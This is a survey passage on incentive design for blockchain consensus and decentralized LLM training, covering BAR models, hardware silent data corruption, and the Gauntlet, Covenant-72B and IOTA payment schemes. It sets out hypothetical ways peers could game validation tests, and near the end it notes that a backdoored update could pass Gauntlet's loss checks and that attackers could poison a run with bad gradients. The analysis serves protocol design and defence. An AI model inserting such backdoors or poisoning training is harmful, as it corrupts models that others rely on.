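*Rational vs Byzantine Players in Consensus-based Blockchains* (Amoussou-Guenou, Biais and colleagues, 2020) studies agreement when no member is assumed to follow the protocol. It returns to the committee whose members can check a proposed block and vote for it, with a separate cost for each action. Of the n members, f are Byzantine and the rest are rational. A block needs ν votes to be accepted. Members who voted for an accepted block earn a reward, but if the block is invalid, all rational members lose a larger amount.

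If f is at least ν, the Byzantine members can approve invalid blocks by themselves. Raising ν above f prevents this, but several equilibria are then possible. The table shows them for a ten-member committee with two Byzantine members and a threshold of five votes.

| Equilibrium | What rational members do | Blocks the committee accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Deadlock | neither check nor vote | none |
| Blind approval | vote without checking | all, including invalid ones |
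| Divided checking | those among the first eight members check before voting, and the last two vote without checking | only valid ones |

Deadlock is an equilibrium because a single vote can't get a block accepted, so nobody wants to pay to cast one. Blind approval is also an equilibrium, since the block will pass whatever any one member does and checking it would waste money.

In the third equilibrium, an invalid block gets at most four votes, two from the Byzantine members and two from the members who don't check. If one of the other rational members also voted without checking, the block could pass, so that member checks, provided the loss from an invalid block is large enough. In this example, the loss has to be around ten times the cost of checking, because most blocks are valid and a check usually finds nothing. The reward also has to cover the cost of voting plus 1.25 times the cost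 of checking.

All three equilibria can exist whenever f < ν < n − f − 1, a range in which rational members are in the majority. An obedient majority would keep invalid blocks out and let valid ones through, but a rational majority does so only if its members all expect one another to play the third equilibrium. Amoussou-Guenou and colleagues also assume that Byzantine members propose only invalid blocks and vote only for those. They conjecture, without proof, that this behaviour does the most damage.

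McMenamin and colleagues want a protocol that rational players always follow. In their model, every player either tries to maximize its tokens or belongs to an adversary, and each player's votes count in proportion to its tokens. They prove that a protocol can keep a shared record under these conditions if and only if it has two properties. Following it must give a rational player strictly more tokens on average than any alternative, and the adversary must not be able to increase its share of the tokens.

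The second property matters because the security of the record depends on players who hold a majority of the tokens following the protocol. Suppose an adversary has 40 of 100 tokens, and the protocol pays out 20 new ones a year. If the adversary collects 12 of them each year, it will own half of all tokens after five years, even if every rational player follows the protocol throughout.

McMenamin and colleagues require a strict gain because they don't accept Aiyer and colleagues' assumption that an indifferent player will obey. They also point out that someone has to record who voted before anyone can be paid, and that this person may profit by leaving others out. Their protocol, Tenderstake, changes the blockchain protocol Tendermint to remove this temptation. They prove that Tenderstake has both properties.

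Another approach is to pay members of a conspiracy to betray it. Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli's TRAP protocol (2022) rewards rational players who pretend to join a coalition and then expose it before it can steal anything. It tolerates k rational players, who may collude, and t Byzantine ones as long as

n > max(3k/2 + 3t, 2(k + t))

With 100 players, ten of them Byzantine, TRAP can tolerate up to 39 rational players, but the other 51 must obey the protocol. Without TRAP's rewards, every rational player who might join a coalition would count as Byzantine, and agreement would require at least 67 obedient players.

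### What obedient nodes can save

A protocol that works when every node is selfish may not use the extra work that altruistic nodes are willing to do. The BAR protocols above enforce the same behaviour on every node, so an altruistic node does no more than a rational one. Martin wanted to let altruistic nodes do more without making the protocol depend on them.

Martin's solution is to give nodes some discretion. Along with the protocol, the designer specifies a set of permitted variations, which he calls the rational envelope. Altruistic nodes follow the protocol itself, while rational nodes may choose any variation in the set. The protocol must keep its guarantees whichever variations they choose, and rational nodes must not be able to gain by going outside the set.

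Martin applied this to broadcasting. In his protocol, ATRB+, each node reports whether its computer is busy or idle, and the protocol picks f + 2 nodes to do most of the forwarding, starting with the idle ones. Nobody can check these reports, so rational nodes always report that they are busy, which the protocol allows. Altruistic nodes report truthfully, so they do more of the forwarding when they are idle.

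Martin assumes that work costs an idle node a tenth of what it costs a busy one. With f = 2, the protocol needs four forwarding nodes. If forwarding costs a busy node 10, the total cost is 40 when four busy nodes do it and 4 when four idle altruists do. If there are no altruists, every node claims to be busy and the nodes share the work equally, but the broadcast still succeeds.

Martin proves that the protocol works but doesn't measure how much it saves, so these savings are theoretical. The protocol also relies on altruists who keep doing extra work while others falsely claim to be busy. If the altruists stop, the nodes lose only efficiency. But with Krum or the median, the model's correctness depends on the obedient workers, so losing too many of them ruins the model.

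### How much of this has reached training

Researchers on distributed training have adopted several of these ideas. Arun and colleagues' referee can prove which provider made a mistake, much as a receipt can be used to prove a storer's fault in BAR-B. The verifier's dilemma is a version of the blind approval equilibrium. The blockchain committee has no reason to check, but the flags that Zhao and colleagues add to training give verifiers one. Su and colleagues come closest to combining all three classes of the BAR model. Their provider may be rational or have an outside motive, and most members of their committee obey the protocol.

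The equilibrium proofs have not carried over to the same extent. With one parameter and an odd number of workers, taking the median makes truthful reporting each worker's best choice whatever the others do, but only if workers don't mind the cost of computing. For most of the payment schemes in earlier sections, the proofs show that honest work pays if all the other workers are honest, but not that it still pays when some of them behave arbitrarily. Aiyer and colleagues proved this stronger result for the log behind their backup service.

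Such a proof is harder for training than for these services. A storer's answer can prove that it cheated because anyone can quickly compare a file with its fingerprint, whereas checking a gradient means computing it again. A node that leaves out one message in a broadcast can lose the whole benefit, but one missing gradient out of a hundred barely changes the model, so the effect on the model gives a worker little reason not to shirk.

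The remaining difference is that training ends. Just TRB keeps nodes obedient by threatening to cut them off from all future broadcasts, and its proof assumes that the broadcasts never end. In a training job with a known last round, this threat can't deter rational workers from shirking in that round. They would then have nothing to lose by shirking in the round before, and so on back to the start. An aggregator can prevent this by holding workers' deposits until the job is over, but a network without an aggregator would need some other way to hold the deposits.

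The lazy strategy could also be a problem for training without a central aggregator. In Gorbunov and colleagues' protocol, every worker needs to receive the others' fingerprints and accusations. If workers forward these for one another, a volunteer with a slow connection has the same reason as a node in the Dolev–Strong protocol to forward fewer of them. Some workers might then ban an attacker while others, who never received the accusation, keep using the attacker's gradients.

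## What keeps workers to the protocol in running systems

Most of the workers in the experiments so far were programs that researchers had written to obey, to cheat or to maximize a payoff. In a real training run, the machines have owners, who may or may not have a reason to follow the protocol. Any reason they have depends on whether one company owns every machine, several hospitals have signed a contract, volunteers all want the same model, or strangers are working for tokens.

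### Clusters with one owner

A company that trains a model in its own data centre installs the same software on every machine and has nothing to gain from a machine skipping a calculation. Apart from sabotage by employees, the only deviations from the protocol to expect are faults.

Faults are routine in large runs. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, describe a recurring job at Meta on about 32,000 graphics processors (GPUs). The job had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, and hardware-related failures caused 78% of them. They put the rate at one failure every 18 minutes with 100,000 GPUs.

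The assumption that honest workers stay in the system therefore fails constantly in a data centre. This does little harm, because whether a GPU fails doesn't depend on how good the model is. In the design by Salpekar and colleagues, GPUs form groups that each hold a full copy of the model. If a GPU fails, only its group restarts. While the other groups compute the next step, the returning group copies the latest parameters from them and sends a gradient of zero. A self-interested worker might send the same zero to save electricity, but here the protocol calls for it. Tests with 256 GPUs suggest that these absences don't significantly affect the quality of the final model.

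Silent data corruption, in which hardware returns a wrong result without raising an error, is closer to Byzantine behaviour. In the Meta job, silent corruption and other numerical errors caused 37 interruptions, or 5.5% of the total. Engineers traced all 37 to seven servers. The investigations took several hours to several days. In one case, 32 consecutive parameters out of two trillion suddenly jumped by more than ten million.

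Convergence proofs assume that the same workers are honest in every round. The seven servers support this assumption for a data centre, since a few bad machines repeatedly caused the same kind of trouble. The owner of a data centre can also remove bad machines permanently, whereas a banned stranger may return under a new name.

Other companies have reported similar problems. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) cites an earlier Meta run that silent corruption interrupted six times in 54 days, and an estimate by Google of one such event every week or two while training its Gemini models. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes how Google immediately repeats any training step with suspicious measurements and compares the results from each device. Google repeated about 0.25% of steps, and 6% of those repeats revealed hardware corruption, or about one step in 6,700. This is a form of inspection, but Google does it itself,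 so it doesn't have to pay anyone else to inspect.

These figures cover only the corruption that engineers noticed. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) found that on faulty machines, the model's loss could stay close to normal while its parameters drifted from their correct values. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) introduced faults into two small language models by flipping four bits in each of 100,000 numbers in 1% of training steps. Faults in the calculation of which earlier words the model should attend to barely changed the loss at first but did the most lasting damage, while faults elsewhere often caused large jumps that faded. A company that looks only for sudden jumps in the loss could therefore miss the most harmful faults.

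Xia and colleagues protect training by repeating the most sensitive calculations and by comparing each machine's internal measurements with the median of the others'. These two safeguards and a third added 1.65% to 6.76% to the running time in tests on models with up to about a billion parameters.

A machine can also make errors only on certain data. *SDCs in the Wild* (2026), which describes production training at ByteDance, reports that chips often develop such faults with age, and that a chip may pass a general stress test but fail on particular training inputs. ByteDance therefore looks for bad chips by rerunning the job that went wrong with the same data, and has dealt with 40 incidents this way.

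For a cluster with one owner, then, the evidence supports assuming that most machines follow the protocol and a few are faulty. It gives less support to limits on the number of faulty machines that assume machines fail independently. Software bugs caused 7.1% of the interruptions at Meta, and a bug in code that every machine runs can corrupt every gradient at once, which taking a median cannot correct. A cluster with one owner can also have a disloyal employee, and Meta's breakdown of causes has no category for sabotage.

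### Consortia

In a consortium, each firm or hospital runs its own machines on its own data. The members know one another's identities, so nobody can register many workers under false names, and a contract can specify what each member must compute. Ford and Böhme exempted such closed groups from their argument against relying on rational behaviour.

A contract can set a penalty much larger than the deposit an anonymous worker could afford, so auditors can deter cheating with fewer checks. But the penalty applies only if someone detects the cheating and proves it. In a federated project, the other members can easily see that a hospital has sent no update, but not that it has tripled its gradients or used a tenth of its data. An auditor could repeat the calculation, but would need the patient records that the hospital joined the project to avoid sharing. Contracts are therefore better at keeping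 members in the project than at stopping them from adjusting their reports to suit the aggregation rule.

This argument concerns incentives and does not measure how members behave. Long (2024), in *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem*, observes that federated learning assumes good actors. Dorner, Chakarov, Yashwanth and their colleagues allow participants to act in their own interest, but they tested programs rather than real firms or hospitals. Their results show that competitors can have a reason to distort their updates, but not how often members under contract do so.

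### Volunteers

Volunteers have less reason to fake work than paid workers do, because a volunteer who wants to save electricity can stop contributing without losing pay, which is easier than inventing plausible gradients. This changes if a project publishes a ranking of contributors or reserves the finished model for the most active ones, because volunteers could then gain rank or access to the model by submitting fake gradients.

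Long describes a training run in which volunteers used consumer hardware to train a 72.5-million-parameter language model in 22 days. A standard machine with eight GPUs would have taken more than three months. The organizers admitted only people on an approved list and assumed that every gradient was correct.

The run's success suggests that nobody on the approved list tried hard to ruin it. It doesn't show whether some volunteers used less data than the protocol required, since the organizers didn't check. The list may have mattered as much as the shared aim. In an open project, someone who dislikes the aim can join and send harmful gradients, even if everyone else means well.

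Participation is also unlikely to stay constant. Folding@home, which uses volunteers' computers to simulate proteins, peaked at over two million devices in March 2020, when the pandemic drew people to its work on the coronavirus. Long calls the peak temporary and points out that even then the network had less than a hundredth of the computing power of the 350,000 GPUs that Meta planned to own by the end of 2024.

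Payment attracts far more hardware. Long estimates that Bitcoin mining, in which computers compete to earn digital currency, used an average of about 17 gigawatts in 2022, around 70 times what those GPUs would draw at full power. But he adds that paying for computation gives workers a clear incentive to fake it.

### How Gauntlet pays for training

Gauntlet is a payment system for training on Bittensor, a blockchain that pays contributors in tokens. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues used it to train a 1.2-billion-parameter language model in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (2025). Anyone could join as a worker, which they call a peer, without giving a name or asking for approval.

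In each round, peers train on some data and upload an update, a compressed list of proposed changes to the model. A validator then decides how useful each update is. For an update Δ, the current parameters x and a sample of data D, it calculates

score = loss(x, D) − loss(x − βΔ, D)

where β is a small step size. If the loss on the sample falls from 3.000 to 2.996, the score is 0.004. An update that makes the model worse gets a negative score.

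These scores vary a lot from round to round, and the validator had time to test only five peers per round. Gauntlet therefore turns the scores into ratings with OpenSkill, a rating system for multiplayer games. A peer's rating rises when its update reduces the loss more than the updates of other peers tested in the same round.

A peer could still earn a good rating by copying someone else's update. To discourage this, Gauntlet assigns each peer its own data and tests its update on both that data and a random sample. Training on a piece of text usually reduces the loss on that text more than on other text. If the update does better on the assigned data, the comparison s is +1, and if it does worse, s is −1. Each peer has a running average μ, updated by

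μ ← γμ + (1 − γ)s

where γ, between 0 and 1, determines how slowly the average changes. If a peer's update does better on its assigned data 80% of the time, μ settles around 0.6. A peer that ignores its assigned data wins this comparison about half the time, so μ stays near zero.

The validator also tests more peers with checks that take less computation. It looks for updates that are missing, late, or wrongly formatted, and for parameters that have fallen too far behind the shared model. Each failure multiplies μ by 0.75, so eight in a row reduce it to about a tenth of its previous value.

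A peer's total score is μ times its rating. Its payment is proportional to the square of the difference between its score and the lowest score. Squaring is meant to discourage owners from splitting their hardware among many identities. Suppose the lowest score is zero and an owner of ten GPUs can either run ten peers that each score 1 or combine the GPUs into one peer. The single peer earns more than the ten together if its score is above √10, or about 3.2.

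Only the 15 peers with the highest scores contribute to the model. Gauntlet scales their updates to equal length before averaging them, so a peer can't gain influence by multiplying its update by a thousand. It then uses only the sign of each entry in the average, so every parameter moves by the same small amount. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious peer may still do harm if the tests don't detect its behavior, or before its score falls.

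### Two possible ways around the tests

A peer might pass both loss tests by copying an update and adding a little training of its own. Suppose the copied update reduces the loss by 0.004 on any data, and a few minutes of training on the peer's assigned data reduce the loss there by another 0.001. The peer then scores 0.005 on its assigned data and 0.004 on random data. The comparison depends only on which score is higher, so the peer passes, and its rating is as good as that of the peer it copied.

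Gauntlet makes copying difficult by accepting uploads only during a short window, in which the copier would have to read the other peer's update and still upload its own. An owner with two identities avoids this problem because it can train once, make a small adjustment for each identity's assigned data, and upload both versions. Squaring the scores discourages owners from splitting their hardware between two weaker peers, but it doesn't prevent this strategy, because both peers get almost the same high score and the owner earns almost twice as much.

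These strategies are hypothetical, and random variation in the scores might make them less profitable than calculated above. Lidin and colleagues don't report testing them. Their simulations compared an ordinary peer with one that used twice as much data and one that was three steps behind. The ratings correctly ranked the peer with more data highest and the slow peer lowest, but none of the three was trying to earn money without doing the work.

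### What participants did in the first run

Lidin and colleagues gave participants a training script that processed about 400,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per round, but allowed them to change it. During the first half of the 20,000-round run, the loss fell faster than in a conventional run with 15 workers that each processed 400,000 tokens. Lidin and colleagues take this as a sign that participants used more data or improved their settings to earn more.

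If so, these workers adapted to the aggregator's rule, contrary to the honest-worker convention, and the model benefited. Gauntlet doesn't require peers to reproduce an exact calculation. A peer that doubles its data departs from the script but may earn more for it. An analysis that allows honest workers only one strategy would therefore miss the behaviour that the payments are meant to encourage.

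The final model did about as well as the conventional one on three standard tests. Both models scored 51.0% on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose a sensible continuation of a text. The comparison is per round, not per unit of computing. Nobody controlled how much data each peer used, and Lidin and colleagues can say only that the total was between 100 and 200 billion tokens. The conventional run used 120 billion.

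The run also relied on a trusted party. For simplicity, the validator with the most tokens at stake chose which peers would contribute and gave newcomers saved copies of the model. Peers could join without approval, but someone still had to evaluate their work honestly.

### Covenant-72B

A later run, described in *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026), used Gauntlet to train a much larger model, with 72 billion parameters, on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Each peer needed at least eight Nvidia B200 data-centre GPUs. Peers trained alone for 30 steps, which took 20 minutes, and then exchanged compressed updates in about 70 seconds.

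The loss tests were much the same as before, but the system scaled the updates relative to their median length.

On average, 24.4 peers were active in each round and 16.9 contributed to the model, with a maximum of 20. The organizers attracted more peers than they could use so that replacements would be ready when someone left. Gauntlet also rejected updates that seemed poor in quality or made in bad faith, such as suspected copies. The averages don't show how many peers cheated, because an excluded peer might have been dishonest, badly configured or surplus.

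At least 70 different identities contributed over the whole run. Lidin and colleagues treat this as a minimum number of participants because identities can change owners. But one owner can also hold several identities, so there may have been fewer than 70 independent participants. The figures don't show whether any of them colluded.

Fewer peers took part than the original schedule required, so the organizers held the learning rate, which sets the step size, constant for 13,500 steps to allow for a longer run. Payments attracted replacements quickly enough to keep the run going, but an analysis with a fixed set of honest workers would leave out the changes in participation and their effect on training.

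The table compares the model's accuracy with that of four others. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, and ARC-Challenge consists of difficult school science questions.

| Model | Participants | Parameters | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B | anyone | 72 billion | 67.1% | 56.8% | 80.6% |
| INTELLECT-1 | approved, over the internet | 10 billion | 32.7% | 44.8% | 70.3% |
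| Psyche Consilience | approved, over the internet | 40 billion | 24.2% | 31.1% | 63.7% |
| LLM360 K2 | one data-centre cluster | 65 billion | 65.5% | 53.8% | 82.9% |
| Llama 2 70B | one data-centre cluster | 70 billion | 65.6% | 57.4% | 84.3% |

Covenant-72B did about as well as the two models of similar size trained in data centres, though one of them, Llama 2, dates from 2023 and is far behind current models. It did much better than the two models trained over the internet by approved participants, but the models also differ in size, data and training method, so this doesn't show that payment works better than an approved list.

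The results show that open participation didn't ruin the model, but they don't rule out a backdoor, such as harmful behaviour that appears only after a rare phrase. Gauntlet tests updates on samples of ordinary text, so an update that inserts a backdoor and also reduces the loss could pass.

### Model hoarding and IOTA

In an earlier project on Bittensor, participants, known as miners, each trained a complete model, and the miner with the best one took the reward. Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues (2025) say in *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* that these winner-takes-all rewards "encouraged model hoarding".

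The company doesn't define the term or give figures, but the term presumably means that miners kept good models to themselves. That would be a sensible response to the rule, since a miner who shared an improvement would help a rival win. The claim is some evidence that paid workers respond to the details of a payment rule. But it comes from a company presenting a replacement for the old system, so it is weaker evidence than a comparison of miners' behavior under both rules would be.

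In IOTA, miners work on one model together, each responsible for some of its layers. Validators pick miners at random, repeat part of their work and compare the results. Miners don't know when a validator is monitoring them, and their pay is proportional to the amount of work that passes. IOTA therefore comes closer than Gauntlet to paying miners for following the protocol. Quinque and colleagues accept that miners can't yet improve the training method, because a validator has to be able to reproduce their calculations.

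IOTA may be able to deter faking without a deposit if it rewards only monitored work. Suppose a validator monitors one period in five, computing costs 6 per period, and a monitored period earns 50 if the work is correct. A miner who always computes earns an average of 10 per period and nets 4. Faking one period saves 6 but reduces the expected reward by 10, so the miner is better off computing. More generally, computing is more profitable than faking whenever the average reward exceeds the cost, and the same condition makes the miner willing to take part. This assumes that fakes never pass and that validators actually repeat the work.

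Quinque and colleagues also report that simulations indicate "stable equilibria". The simulations measure how much miners' scores fluctuate depending on how often the system synchronizes and how long scores last. These are not Nash equilibria, because the simulated miners can't choose between honest work and faking. Another proposed safeguard, which looks for miners whose presence increases the loss, assumes that miners on different layers don't coordinate. Quinque and colleagues tried it in a simplified simulation of 25 miners and left it out of the initial release.

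### A completed run and an equilibrium

Covenant-72B produced a working model, but this doesn't show that honest training was each peer's best strategy. In the earlier example of five workers and a median, two workers sent zeros and the output was still correct. Similarly, if three of the 17 or so contributors in a typical round had sent near-copies of other updates, the model would have learned from only about 14 independent updates, and the run might have looked much the same from outside.

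Researchers could test whether honest training pays best by adding peers to the network that copy updates, share one update between two identities, or train on only a tenth of their data. They could then compare those peers' earnings, net of computing costs, with those of peers that do all the work. Even if the honest peers earned more, the test would cover only the strategies the researchers had thought of. An equilibrium proof covers every strategy in its model, but it holds only under the assumed costs and rewards.

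Those rewards are unstable because their value depends on the token price. A fall in the price could give many peers at once a reason to leave or fake their work, as could the rise in electricity prices considered earlier. A run that finished while tokens were valuable is therefore weak evidence about what would happen after the price fell.

Payments also have little influence on someone willing to lose money. Long suggests that if outsiders considered a training run dangerous, they could spend large sums to derail it by repeatedly joining and sending bad gradients. He regards this as a possible emergency brake. It would work only if the network's checks were imperfect, and attackers with worse motives could do the same to a harmless model.
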